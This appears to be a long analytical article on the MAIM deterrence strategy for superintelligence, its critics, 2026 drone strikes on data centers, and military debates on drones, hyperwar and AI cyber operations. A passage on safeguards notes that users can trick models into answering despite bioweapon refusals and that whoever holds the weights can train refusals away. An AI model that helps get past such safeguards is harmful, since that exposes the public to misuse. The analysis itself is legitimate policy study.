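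Hendrycks and colleagues also briefly reject two other strategies. One is to leave AI developers, chips and models unrestricted, which they consider no strategy at all for national security. The other is a voluntary moratorium once models become hazardous. They object that armed forces want some of the hazardous abilities, such as hacking, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Kissinger and Allison rejected a pause partly because states would lose sovereignty. Like the moratorium's supporters, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to hold off on superintelligence, but they expect states to do so out of fear of sabotage.

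### Keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors

Deterrence does little against a terrorist group, which may have no data center to lose and may not care about retaliation. The authors would instead limit what such groups can obtain, as governments already do with the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They propose controls on chips, model weights and finished AI systems.

Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote in TIME that governments should treat advanced chips more like uranium. Sellers would keep close records of where chips go, and federal agencies would have the power to shut down smuggling routes. Some controls would be built into the chips themselves. A chip could report its location and refuse to work outside an approved region, or prove to a distant party what software it is running. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that the location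 feature was presumably feasible but that nobody had added it.

Whoever steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) gets the result of a very expensive training run without paying for it. The Center for AI Safety's summary says developers should guard weights like classified intelligence. That seems to conflict with Hendrycks's wish to let China see what the labs are doing, unless the aim is to stop terrorists and criminals, who have far fewer resources than a superpower's spies. But a foreign agency that steals a model may not guard it well either.

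*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes restricting open-weight models once they have advanced skills in virology or cyberattack. Only two months earlier, Nolan noted, Schmidt had urged the United States to invest in open-source AI to compete with the Chinese company DeepSeek. These positions are compatible as long as open models stay below the dangerous level, but someone would have to set that level, and a company that had spent heavily on an open model would press for a high one.

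Finally, developers would build safeguards into their models so that they refuse to help with bioweapons, much as firms selling synthetic DNA screen out dangerous orders. Hendrycks told Frazier that such safeguards were fairly easy to add and that testing a model for misuse took about a week. Mowshowitz was less confident. He observed in 2025 that users could trick any developer's model into answering, unless the developer was willing to cripple its usefulness. These safeguards also depend on keeping a model's weights secure, since someone with a copy can train the model to stop refusing.

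### Competing without racing to superintelligence

*Superintelligence Strategy* would have the United States keep competing with China, but in areas where getting ahead does not threaten the other side's survival. Hendrycks mentioned robotics, AI chips and drones. He compared this with the later Cold War, when the superpowers kept competing but had given up trying to regain a nuclear monopoly.

The military part of the plan includes drones, along with AI for analyzing intelligence and helping commanders. Chips are the largest item in the economic part. American companies depend on factories in Taiwan for their most advanced AI chips, so a Chinese invasion could cut off the supply, which Hendrycks and Schmidt called a "glaring vulnerability". The plan would have more chips made in the United States. It would also make it easier for AI scientists to immigrate, and would cushion the effects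 of automation before they cause political unrest.

The legal proposal covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. An agent would owe a duty of reasonable care to the public and a further duty of care to the person it serves, and it would not be allowed to lie. If a customer told an agent to harass a neighbor, Hendrycks thought the company would want to hold the customer responsible, even though the agent ran on the company's servers. He expected liability law to shift some of the cost back to companies and slow the spread of agents a little, which he considered reasonable. Mowshowitz pointed out that the proposal leaves open whether the user, the developer or the company that deployed the agent would pay for harm it does.

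### How the parts depend on one another

Deterrence works only if few actors can build the most dangerous systems, so it depends on nonproliferation to keep that number small. Intelligence agencies might be able to watch a handful of giant data centers in two or three countries, but they could not watch thousands of smaller ones running smuggled chips or stolen models. Threats would also fail to deter many of the owners of these smaller centers.

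Nonproliferation in turn needs deterrence. If the United States and China were racing toward superintelligence, their developers would have little time for safeguards, and neither government would want to help the other catch smugglers. Fear of sabotage slows both countries down and gives each some leverage to demand inspections.

Competitiveness gives both governments something to pursue in the meantime. It also protects their ability to deter each other, because a country that has lost its chip supply or fallen far behind in drones is in a poor position to threaten anyone, and may be more tempted to gamble on superintelligence to recover. But competitiveness is also in tension with the other two parts. The same chips and engineers that strengthen an economy could be used for recursive self-improvement, so the more a country competes, the more its rival has to rely on inspection or spying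 to tell which it is doing.

"Superintelligence Strategy" does not treat the standoff as permanent. Its conclusion describes a future in which countries grow rich from ordinary AI and become less hostile to one another. States might then agree on how to share the benefits of superintelligence before developing it slowly under joint supervision. Hendrycks told Frazier that rivals might accept a project on such terms, though only "much later on". MAIM is therefore a way to delay superintelligence through mutual threats until states can reach an agreement much like the ones Kissinger wanted.

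### A description or a recommendation?

Readers have disagreed about whether the authors are describing how the world works or urging governments to make it work that way, partly because the paper's wording varies. In the abstract, MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. In the summary it is "already approaching", and in the FAQ it "may soon exist". Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing "where the world might be at later" and was not claiming China was discussing the idea.

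One of those questions is whether the paper advocates attacking other countries' AI facilities, and the authors answer "No". But the paper has a section on how states should maintain MAIM, and in TIME Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote that the United States "must make clear" that destabilizing projects will provoke retaliation. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety said in a statement that policymakers "must put this strategy into action". *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accordingly treats MAIM as a regime the paper proposes.

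Mowshowitz distinguished the claim that a crude form of MAIM is what happens by default from the claim that governments would be wise to build a better form on purpose. The first claim, as the abstract puts it, is too strong. Data centers are already vulnerable to attack, but vulnerability does not deter governments until they believe a rival would exploit it, and by Hendrycks's own account Beijing had probably not yet considered the matter in March 2025.

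The second claim is plainly a recommendation, but it is compatible with the "No". A strategist can advise a country to build missiles and announce when it would fire them while hoping it never does. But the advice has consequences even if nobody attacks, because a government that follows it will prepare cyberattacks on foreign data centers and tell its rivals. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later reply to critics, kept both claims, that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway and that the right stabilizing measures could turn that impulse into deterrence.

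## Whether the threat of sabotage would deter

MAIM works only if a government that could race to superintelligence holds back because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Analysts at RAND, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and elsewhere doubt that this expectation would stop a government. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to them in September 2025. Their reply makes a good case that a race would be dangerous whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, but it is less convincing on whether the threat of sabotage would prevent a race.

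### How likely sabotage would have to be

An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much the threat has to achieve. Suppose success is worth 100 to the racing state, while sabotage costs it 20 in lost chips, money and time. Holding back is worth 0. Let x be the chance that rivals detect the project and stop it. The expected value of racing is then

100(1 − x) − 20x = 100 − 120x

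Racing is worthwhile as long as this is above zero, so the threat of sabotage deters it only if x is above about 83 percent. This threshold is high because the prize is much larger than the loss.

Now suppose rivals have a 90 percent chance of detecting the project and an 80 percent chance of stopping a project they have detected, so x is only 72 percent. Racing is then worth 13.6, so the state races. Better spying alone would not deter it, since even certain detection would raise x only to 80 percent.

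Setting the value of holding back at 0 also favors MAIM. MIRI pointed out in its critique that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the loser of the race as facing subjugation or destruction. A government that expects its rival to carry on regardless might therefore value holding back at −50. It would then race whatever the odds of sabotage, because even certain sabotage, at −20, is better than −50.

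Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a related problem in a 2025 commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argued that a state loses about as much by halting its own AI program as by having a rival sabotage it. In the example, holding back would then also mean a loss of 20, and x would have to reach 100 percent before racing stopped being the better choice.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a state races anyway. Threats aimed at recursive self-improvement would push the state toward less dangerous methods, and protecting its data centers would use up money it could have spent on research. This defends MAIM as a way to slow a race, which is a weaker claim than the original paper's. They could have answered the RAND objection more directly by noting that a state that refrains from automating AI research can keep its chatbots, its drones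 and most of its AI industry, so it should lose much less than it would by halting the whole program. But that helps only if rivals can tell permitted work from forbidden work.

### Whether rivals could see the project

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubted that rivals could observe each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Spies can count chips and data centers, he argued, but may miss advances in algorithms, model architecture or the efficient use of data. His example was DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which cost much less to build than American frontier models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by it. Arnold also expected developers to spread their work over many sites and governments to release false information about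 their progress. A fast breakthrough might be complete before analysts understood the evidence.

With poor observation, Washington might miss a Chinese project altogether, or it might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Such false alarms start fights and also weaken deterrence, because a threat restrains a state only if complying keeps it safe. If a state in the example has a 50 percent chance of being sabotaged even when it holds back, its expected loss from holding back is 10, and x has to exceed about 92 percent for the threat to deter it.

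Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They write that intelligence agencies will spy on rivals' AI projects anyway, and that most labs have remarkably lax security. They also cite projections that recursive self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to notice. In the longer run, they expect the threat of sabotage to get rivals to agree to inspections. MIRI had already called this circular, since a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

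Ordinary spying might provide enough evidence to break that circle, though more easily for Beijing than for Washington. Arnold thought Chinese labs were probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones, because they have close ties to a government that faces few limits on counterintelligence. Many Chinese companies publish their models, but a published model reveals little about the next one. The threat would therefore restrain the United States more than China, which is an awkward result for a strategy addressed to American officials. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that not knowing what a rival is doing is dangerous in any race. That danger is a reason to fear the race, but it doesn't make the detection that MAIM relies on any more likely.

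### What would trigger an attack

Wildeford and Delaney argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. A state could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. MIRI's critique added that making a model better at programming probably also makes it better at AI research, whether or not anyone intends that. Developers cannot reliably predict how good the next model will be, and they can improve it considerably after training. The critique concluded that a red line at fully automated research is about as late as possible and leaves almost no margin for error.

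Hendrycks and Khoja defend that line. If a huge number of AIs in a rival state are building the next generation with no human involvement, they write, disruption is clearly warranted. They agree that "AGI" would be too vague a trigger, but they deny that deterrence needs exact thresholds in advance. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Governments could clarify their red lines in talks, and if talks failed, they could use a small act of sabotage to show a rival that it had crossed one.

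The power grid shows how vagueness can deter, but a blackout is obvious to everyone, while the automation of research could be hard to detect. A laboratory could automate its research a little more each month, keep a few employees to approve the machines' proposals, and claim that people were still in charge. Its rivals would have to decide whether those employees had any real control, perhaps relying on a single informant.

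MIRI's critique would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute needed for frontier models. Inspectors could check compliance with such a line much more easily, but it would be harder to agree on because both countries would have to give up a good deal of useful AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier lines, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to. Hendrycks and Khoja have answered the claim that every deterrent needs a precise trigger, but not the concern that their own example of a trigger would be very hard to apply.

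### Whether sabotage would stop a project for long

Sabotage may only delay AI development. According to MIRI's critique, developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if something corrupts it. Even Stuxnet, the usual precedent, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. Malicious software aimed at AI chips would have to work on different kinds of hardware run by different companies, and engineers could stop it by switching off the power.

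The critic had also taken part in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other. Both sides slowed down, but in the critic's experience neither hacking nor physical strikes ever halted AI development. The critic acknowledged that the sample was limited. The outcome of such a game also depends heavily on what its designers assume about sabotage.

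Mazarr, restating the RAND commentary in 2026, argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja have a much smaller set of targets in mind. They write that a frontier project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to bury easily, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

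Both estimates could be right. If a project depends on five sites, an attacker needs to disable only those five, at least until the work moves elsewhere. Sabotage is therefore most likely to succeed while developers concentrate their compute, but the threat gives them a reason to spread it out.

### The data-center attacks of 2026

Evidence about physical attacks came in 2026, when armed forces struck data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine. In *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, Hall (2026) called these attacks a new front in war. On March 1, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it, Fortune (2026) reported. Two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati cloud region went offline. The outages affected banking and payments, Kahn (2026) reported. The Uptime Institute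 considered this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

Amazon warned at the time that recovery would be "prolonged", in a statement carried by Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. In September it said it could not restore data held only at two of the sites, though most customers had resumed operations in other regions, according to Mint's *Decoded*.

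In October, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centers belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The sites housed three supercomputers with American-designed Nvidia chips, Mint reported, and Russia has had trouble getting advanced chips since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. One October strike disabled parts of Russia's largest data center, a 63-megawatt campus in Kaluga, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*.

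These attacks support MAIM in one important respect, by showing that a few drones can put a data center out of action for months. Damaging its power or cooling is enough, even if the servers survive. Ukraine also did this to a nuclear power without provoking a nuclear response, at least in the days that followed.

The attacks offer less support for MAIM on deterrence. None of the attackers was trying to stop a superintelligence. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the Amazon sites supported enemy intelligence, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*, and Ukraine was retaliating. All the attackers were already at war, so their behavior is weak evidence of what China would do to an American data center in peacetime. Russia had struck Ukrainian data centers even though its own were within range of Ukrainian drones.

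Amazon's customers recovered by moving their work elsewhere, as MAIM's critics would predict. A frontier developer could also keep copies of a model in several places, but it would have more trouble finding enough spare chips to continue training. An American company could at least buy replacement chips more easily than Yandex can.

### Escalation between nuclear powers

Countries can deter sabotage, too. Wildeford and Delaney pointed to the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy, in which the Pentagon said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A Chinese leader considering an attack on an American AI project would have to weigh possible American domination years later against the risk of nuclear war that week. He might well choose to wait, and if American officials expect him to, the threat of sabotage will not restrain them.

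The greater worry in the RAND commentary was that leaders would not wait. In a passage that Mazarr quotes, he and his colleagues predicted that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold described how this might start a war neither side wanted, since each government would have a reason to attack first if it thought the other was about to attack its projects.

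Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race causes this danger and MAIM reduces it. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer war to domination even if nobody had proposed MAIM. An escalation ladder at least gives such a country options short of war. They also reject the RAND analysts' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and sabotage is self-defense against it.

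Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also attribute the danger to the race. They list preventive war among the race's catastrophic risks, and think it particularly plausible if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others. They prefer cooperation and endorse deterrence only tentatively ("perhaps"), provided governments craft it carefully.

The reply is sound if leaders already fear that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough, because an agreed escalation ladder is then safer than improvisation. But if they don't yet fear this, telling them which data centers are legitimate targets could make them start. Mazarr, writing in early 2026, thought neither government expected such a breakthrough. American officials believed they were ahead and would stay there, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which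 everyday use of AI mattered as much as having the best model.

Fear could spread even if it had little basis. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argued that AGI would not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. He reasoned that the attacker could never test its plan in real conditions and that the defender could use decoys and isolate its networks. In the same collection, Mueller in effect replied that leaders act on what they believe. A president who wrongly thought that Beijing was about to neutralize American missiles might order an attack.

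### How the threat differs from nuclear deterrence

Besides threatening prevention instead of retaliation, MAIM differs from MAD in several ways. Most of the differences below come from Wildeford and Delaney's comparison.

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | Sabotage of AI projects (MAIM) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A missile launch | Progress toward superintelligence, with no agreed threshold |
| Warning | The launch is plain to see | The project may look like ordinary AI work |
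| Chance that the response works | Very high | Unknown |
| Cost of waiting | Low, if enough weapons survive to retaliate | The state may lose its last chance to act |
| Danger from the technology itself | Weapons stay inert until someone fires them | The AI may escape control even if nobody attacks |
| Shared understanding | Strong on both sides | Little so far |

Hendrycks and Khoja consider most of the comparison with MAD unhelpful and liken MAIM instead to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program. They argue that a state that plans to act first does not need weapons that can survive an attack. Its rivals also do not have to know who sabotaged them, since the risk of losing a project can deter them whoever is responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja also set a lower standard of success, because MAIM needs to hold for only some years, while MAD has had to hold for decades.

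They are largely right about attribution, but the Iranian precedent has become less reassuring since they cited it. By March 2026 the United States and Iran were at war, and in September Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, saw no sign of the war easing. The war may have had many causes, but the campaign of preemption ended in open war, which is a reason to be wary of preemption between nuclear powers.

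The most serious difference between MAIM and MAD is the danger of waiting. Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Had he been wrong, the Soviet Union could still have retaliated from its submarines. A Chinese official who waited after receiving an ambiguous report about an American laboratory might leave China with no effective response if the report was true.

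### What would make the threat stronger

The threat of sabotage would be much more likely to deter if a project lasted long enough for rivals to make two attempts. If each attempt has an independent 80 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 96 percent. With 90 percent detection, x rises from 72 to about 86 percent, just enough to deter. Real attempts would not be independent, since engineers would repair the weakness that the first one exposed. Still, deterrence depends heavily on whether recursive self-improvement would take months, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, or only weeks.

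Rivals could also increase the losses from failure. With x at 72 percent, the state in the example would hold back if it stood to lose more than about 39 from failure, instead of 20. Sanctions or attacks on targets unrelated to AI might add that much. MIRI warned in its critique that this would turn MAIM from denial, which makes a project fail, into punishment, which makes the country suffer for trying. Strategists often consider denial more stable.

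A threat also has to be believable. If the racing state sees only a 70 percent chance that its rival would dare to act, x falls from 72 to about 50 percent. Small, openly acknowledged acts of sabotage would help show that the rival was serious. But the racing state can make commitments too. Wildeford and Delaney suggested that the United States could promise massive retaliation for any attack, harden its data centers and make its progress hard to assess. They called this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

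A country that makes a believable threat of sabotage must also assure its rival that it will hold back itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Sabotage can change this by making it worse to race alone than for both countries to hold back. A country that trusts its rival to hold back would then do the same, but one that expects its rival to race would still race. Inspections would therefore both catch cheating and reassure a government that its own restraint is not foolish.

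The RAND critics have since proposed making sabotage less effective. Mazarr recommends that both powers promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse and harden its own. In April 2026, David Frelinger and Mazarr's co-author Mueller made a similar case for resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argued that a tougher AI industry, together with defenses against an adversary's AI-enabled forces, would deter conflict without restricting progress toward AGI.

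This is close to the opposite of what Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend. A government would have to choose between protecting its largest data centers and leaving them exposed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps. If he is right, no single project would be worth a war, and protecting the data centers is the safer choice. If a state could gain a decisive lead within months, protection might only push its rivals to attack before construction was finished.

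## Retired commanders and defense officials on AI warfare and an unready Pentagon

Retired commanders who write about AI worry about the drones, targeting software and hacking tools that armies already use, and mostly leave superintelligence aside. They think the US military buys, trains and organizes too slowly to keep up, and most of their case would hold even if AGI never arrived.

### Hyperwar

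John Allen, a retired Marine general, commanded American and allied forces in Afghanistan. In July 2017 he and Amir Husain, who ran an AI company, published "On Hyperwar" in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. Breaking Defense summarized their vision as battles too fast for the human mind, with machines choosing tactics and targets largely by themselves. In World War II, "hyperwar" had meant a war with many theaters at once. Husain and Allen kept the idea of simultaneous action but added speed. Humans would set broad goals, and machines would make thousands of smaller decisions without further instructions.

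Armed forces often describe combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The side that completes the loop faster can act again before its enemy has responded. Husain predicted in C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) that AI would shorten the loop until keeping humans in it became almost impossible in most places.

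He thought this would erode advantages the United States had bought. The United States can afford to train pilots for years, but a poorer country could train software in simulation and install it in every aircraft it owned. An old fighter without a cockpit could make turns no human could survive, and might beat a newer one with a pilot. Allen and Husain (2018), in *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*, extended the argument to manpower, which matters less once machines do soldiers' work.

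Allen and Husain had little evidence from combat and relied on invented scenes and comparisons with cavalry, the rifled musket and blitzkrieg. The nearest real case Husain mentioned was militias flying remote-controlled commercial drones into air-defense radars. *On War and Hyperwar* says that discussion of future battlefields is too often speculation inspired by science fiction, which was a fair criticism in 2017.

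Husain wanted more money for AI research and better training for the people who would use it. He also wanted care in deciding how much control to give machines, since too little human control too soon would be unsafe and too much would be slow. By 2021, he and Allen had put organization first, describing America's challenge in *AI Will Change War* (Allen and Husain, 2021) as reorganizing its forces to adopt safer and more explainable AI.

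### Cheap drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gave later authors the evidence that Allen and Husain lacked. Milley and Schmidt (2024) emphasized cost in *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future*. A simple drone steered through a camera can cost $500, and ten of them can disable a $10 million Russian tank. They reported that such drones accounted for more than two-thirds of the Russian tanks Ukraine had recently taken out. Defense is also expensive. By their figures, Iran's missile and drone attack on Israel in April 2024 cost at most $100 million, but Israel and the United States spent more than $2 billion stopping it.

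Ratios like these make attackers look more successful than they are. Israel spent the money to protect its cities and air bases, which are worth far more than Iran's drones. The ratio matters more in a long war, when the defender may run out of interceptors. Schmidt made this point in a 2026 interview with Gardels, in *AI & Drones*. He said Russia aims to build 1,000 Shahed attack drones a day, while Lockheed Martin made 600 Patriot interceptors in all of the previous year. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because defenders can shoot down many Shaheds with guns or cheap interceptor drones and save their Patriots for ballistic missiles. But a country without enough of these cheaper defenses could use up a year's production of Patriots in a day.

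Schmidt (2025), writing with Greg Grant in *The Dawn of Automated Warfare*, described how the fighting in Ukraine had changed since their first visit in September 2022, when tanks, artillery and trenches dominated the battlefield. Three years later, they wrote, Ukrainian drones accounted for 90 percent of destroyed Russian armored vehicles and 80 percent of Russian casualties, and a unit's strength depended on how many skilled drone operators it had. Schmidt told Gardels that the share of casualties had reached 96 percent by March 2026. Such figures probably come from Ukrainian forces, who have reasons to overstate them, and Schmidt invests in companies that supply those forces with drones.

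In much of this "automated warfare," a person steers the drone by remote control until it hits. Schmidt's argument for automation starts with jamming. When the enemy cuts the link to the operator, the drone either becomes useless or finishes the attack on its own, and he expects every serious military to choose drones that can finish the attack. The evidence that drones already do this on a large scale is thin. *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, in Foreign Affairs, reports that the Ukrainian company Saker claimed its Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale, but Saker makes the drone and has an interest in saying so.

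Milley and Schmidt wanted the Pentagon to buy weapons through shorter contracts, because its ten-year procurement cycles can commit it to equipment long after the technology is outdated. They also wanted it to spread the money among more companies. Five large firms received over 30 percent of the department's contract money in 2022, while venture-backed companies won less than 1 percent of its contracts in 2023. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an Army War College article, also proposes judging purchases by cost per effect, such as what the Army pays to disable one tank.

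Milley and Schmidt also wanted to let small, mobile units make their own combat decisions, with US special forces as a possible model. An enemy would then be less likely to paralyze a unit by cutting its link to headquarters. They wanted more training with drones and AI as well.

### Buying drones without a plan for using them

David Petraeus led American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan and later ran the CIA. He and Isaac Flanagan argue that the Pentagon lacks ideas for using drones even more than it lacks drones. In their 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn't ready for it*, they expect autonomous machines to form units the size of platoons or even battalions that share information and coordinate without people. They write that the side that waits for human approval will lose.

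They think the United States makes too few drones. Ukraine assembled about 3.5 million in 2025 and might reach seven million in 2026, while the United States makes 300,000 to 400,000 a year. But a larger stockpile would not solve the harder problem of commanding the drones. A captain can give a lieutenant a vague order and trust him to interpret it, but with a battalion of drones, someone has to decide beforehand what they may attack, where, when they must stop, and who answers for their mistakes.

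Petraeus and Flanagan's main American example is Replicator, a Pentagon program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly. It delivered only hundreds, according to Hvylya's *Pentagon's Replicator program promises thousands of autonomous systems, delivers only hundreds*, which reports on their essay, and it had no concept of how the systems would fight together. They add that the US military has no joint doctrine for autonomous formations and that no major command is responsible for writing one. They warn that Washington could end up with "autonomous trinkets instead of autonomous warfare" (quoted in Hvylya's *Autonomous trinkets*).

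They also contrast Ukrainian drone units, which update their software every two weeks, with NATO, which takes 15 to 20 months to revise its doctrine, according to Hvylya's *Ukraine updates drone software every two weeks*. The comparison is unfair to NATO because doctrine, unlike software, would confuse soldiers if it changed every two weeks. A better comparison would be with how long American units take to update their drones.

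By May 2026, money was no longer the obvious obstacle, because the president's budget request for 2027 included $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare. That was an increase of 24,000 percent, according to Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026), which implies a budget of less than $250 million the year before. Petraeus and Flanagan responded that hardware without doctrine leads to waste. They have a good case, since few organizations could spend the money well after their budget grew more than 200-fold in a year.

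### Danzig on cyber

Danzig makes a similar complaint about software in his 2025 RAND paper, subtitled *The Fierce Urgency of Now*. His main claim, as he put it to ChinaTalk, is that the first-mover advantage in cyber is "significant but perishable". It is significant because a flaw in a widely used program is present in every copy, and AI lets a government find many such flaws at once. It will fade as rivals get similar tools and find many of the same flaws. Danzig thinks this holds whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

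An invented example shows why he cares so much about the Pentagon's habits. Suppose the US Navy gets a flaw-finding model six months before China does. If the Navy can test and install the repairs across its ships in four months, the flaws will be fixed before China gets its model. If the repairs take ten months, the ships will be exposed for four months to an enemy that knows where the flaws are, even though the Navy had the same technical lead.

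Fixing flaws is often slower than finding them. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* points out that hospitals and utilities need their systems running all day and cannot fix every flaw. Faster discovery can therefore give attackers more opportunities. Warships have a similar problem. A government that uses AI to find thousands of flaws but can repair only a few hundred could be less safe if the list leaks or rivals compile their own.

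Danzig also wants the United States to be able to plant exploits in opponents' systems as a deterrent. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026), a former head of cyber policy at the Pentagon, observes that cyberattacks have almost always had limited, tactical effects. Attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, work within complex secrecy rules, and find enough experts. He expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. That supports Danzig on the scale of attacks, but if a government still can't predict what its exploits will do, it can't be sure they will deter anyone.

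The pace of change since Danzig wrote supports his sense of urgency. A reader noted on ChinaTalk that he had been fairly cautious about AI's ability to exploit flaws, as opposed to finding them. Four months after he wrote, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a state actor had used AI to run an espionage campaign.

Danzig also warns against using AGI as an excuse for delay. He told ChinaTalk that officials partly justify their passivity by saying that AGI will change everything. He doubts that AGI will come like the Messiah and sweep everything away. The armed forces would still have to fit it into existing ships, networks and staffs. He compares this to the early nuclear age, when some people thought the bomb made strong conventional forces unnecessary, but later realized they still needed them for smaller conflicts.

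Teddy Collins, who helped write the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, asked Danzig whether preparing for near-term automation might leave the Pentagon with less staff time to prepare for far more capable AI. Danzig favored focusing on the near term, arguing that expertise, practice in absorbing new tools and good relations with the frontier companies are also the best preparation for an uncertain future. His argument is convincing for hiring engineers and repairing software, which would help in either case, but less so for problems that today's AI does not raise in the same form, such as what a president should do if a rival seems close to superintelligence.

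Danzig said that the Pentagon did not need a wake-up call but needed to get out of bed, and it has since started to act. US Cyber Command, which runs military cyber operations, got its first dedicated AI funding in 2026, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Its operational arm has about 6,200 people in 135 teams from five services, each with its own training and priorities. An analysis in War on the Rocks concluded that its way of managing talent makes speed nearly impossible. In July 2026, a year after Danzig's paper, Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's current head of cyber policy, called for a move from "human speed to machine speed" and said the military still had to become the first mover, according to Lexington Institute's *7.24 Katherine Sutton Transcript* (2026).

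### Which claims need AGI

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Cheap drones can destroy tanks in large numbers (Milley and Schmidt) | Remote control and trained operators, with little AI |
| A drone can finish its attack after jamming (Gardels's interview with Schmidt) | Software that recognizes and follows a target |
| AI can find software flaws on a large scale (ChinaTalk's interview with Danzig) | Current frontier models |
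| Battalions of drones can coordinate without people (Petraeus and Flanagan) | Much better autonomy than armies have shown so far, but only for a narrow set of tasks |
| Machines can plan and run most of a war (Husain and Allen) | Something close to AGI |

Only the full version of hyperwar comes close to requiring AGI, because a system that planned campaigns, managed supplies and adapted to surprises would do the work of an entire military staff. The proposed reforms do not depend on AGI, since a Pentagon that signs shorter contracts, trains more drone operators and repairs its software faster will benefit from existing AI.

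Zweibelson, who directs an innovation group at US Space Command, makes an argument that does depend on AGI. In his scenario in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, China announces AGI in 2027, Washington takes emergency powers to seize control of OpenAI, and the countries that control such systems make a century of progress in several years. If that happened, the number of drones the Army bought in 2026 would hardly matter.

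### Whether Ukraine is a good guide

Ukraine may not be a good model for American wars. Schmidt and Grant themselves say it turned to drones largely because it was short of conventional weapons and soldiers. An air force that controls the sky has other ways to destroy tanks. The small drones that work in Ukraine also could not cross the Taiwan Strait. Milley and Schmidt accept this and say Taiwan would need underwater drones, mobile sea mines and aircraft that can fly much longer over the ocean. That is reasonable, but such weapons would cost far more than $500 each, so their essay's most striking figures would no longer apply.

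The war with Iran was a better test, because the United States had the airpower that Ukraine lacks. American forces carried out over 13,000 strikes in a 39-day campaign that began in February 2026, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). Iran still launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, destroyed or damaged at least eight US aircraft, and kept its hold on the Strait of Hormuz. Schmidt told Gardels that even if defenders intercepted 97 percent of such weapons, the rest could sink a tanker or hit a data center. At that rate, about 200 of the weapons Iran launched would have gotten through.

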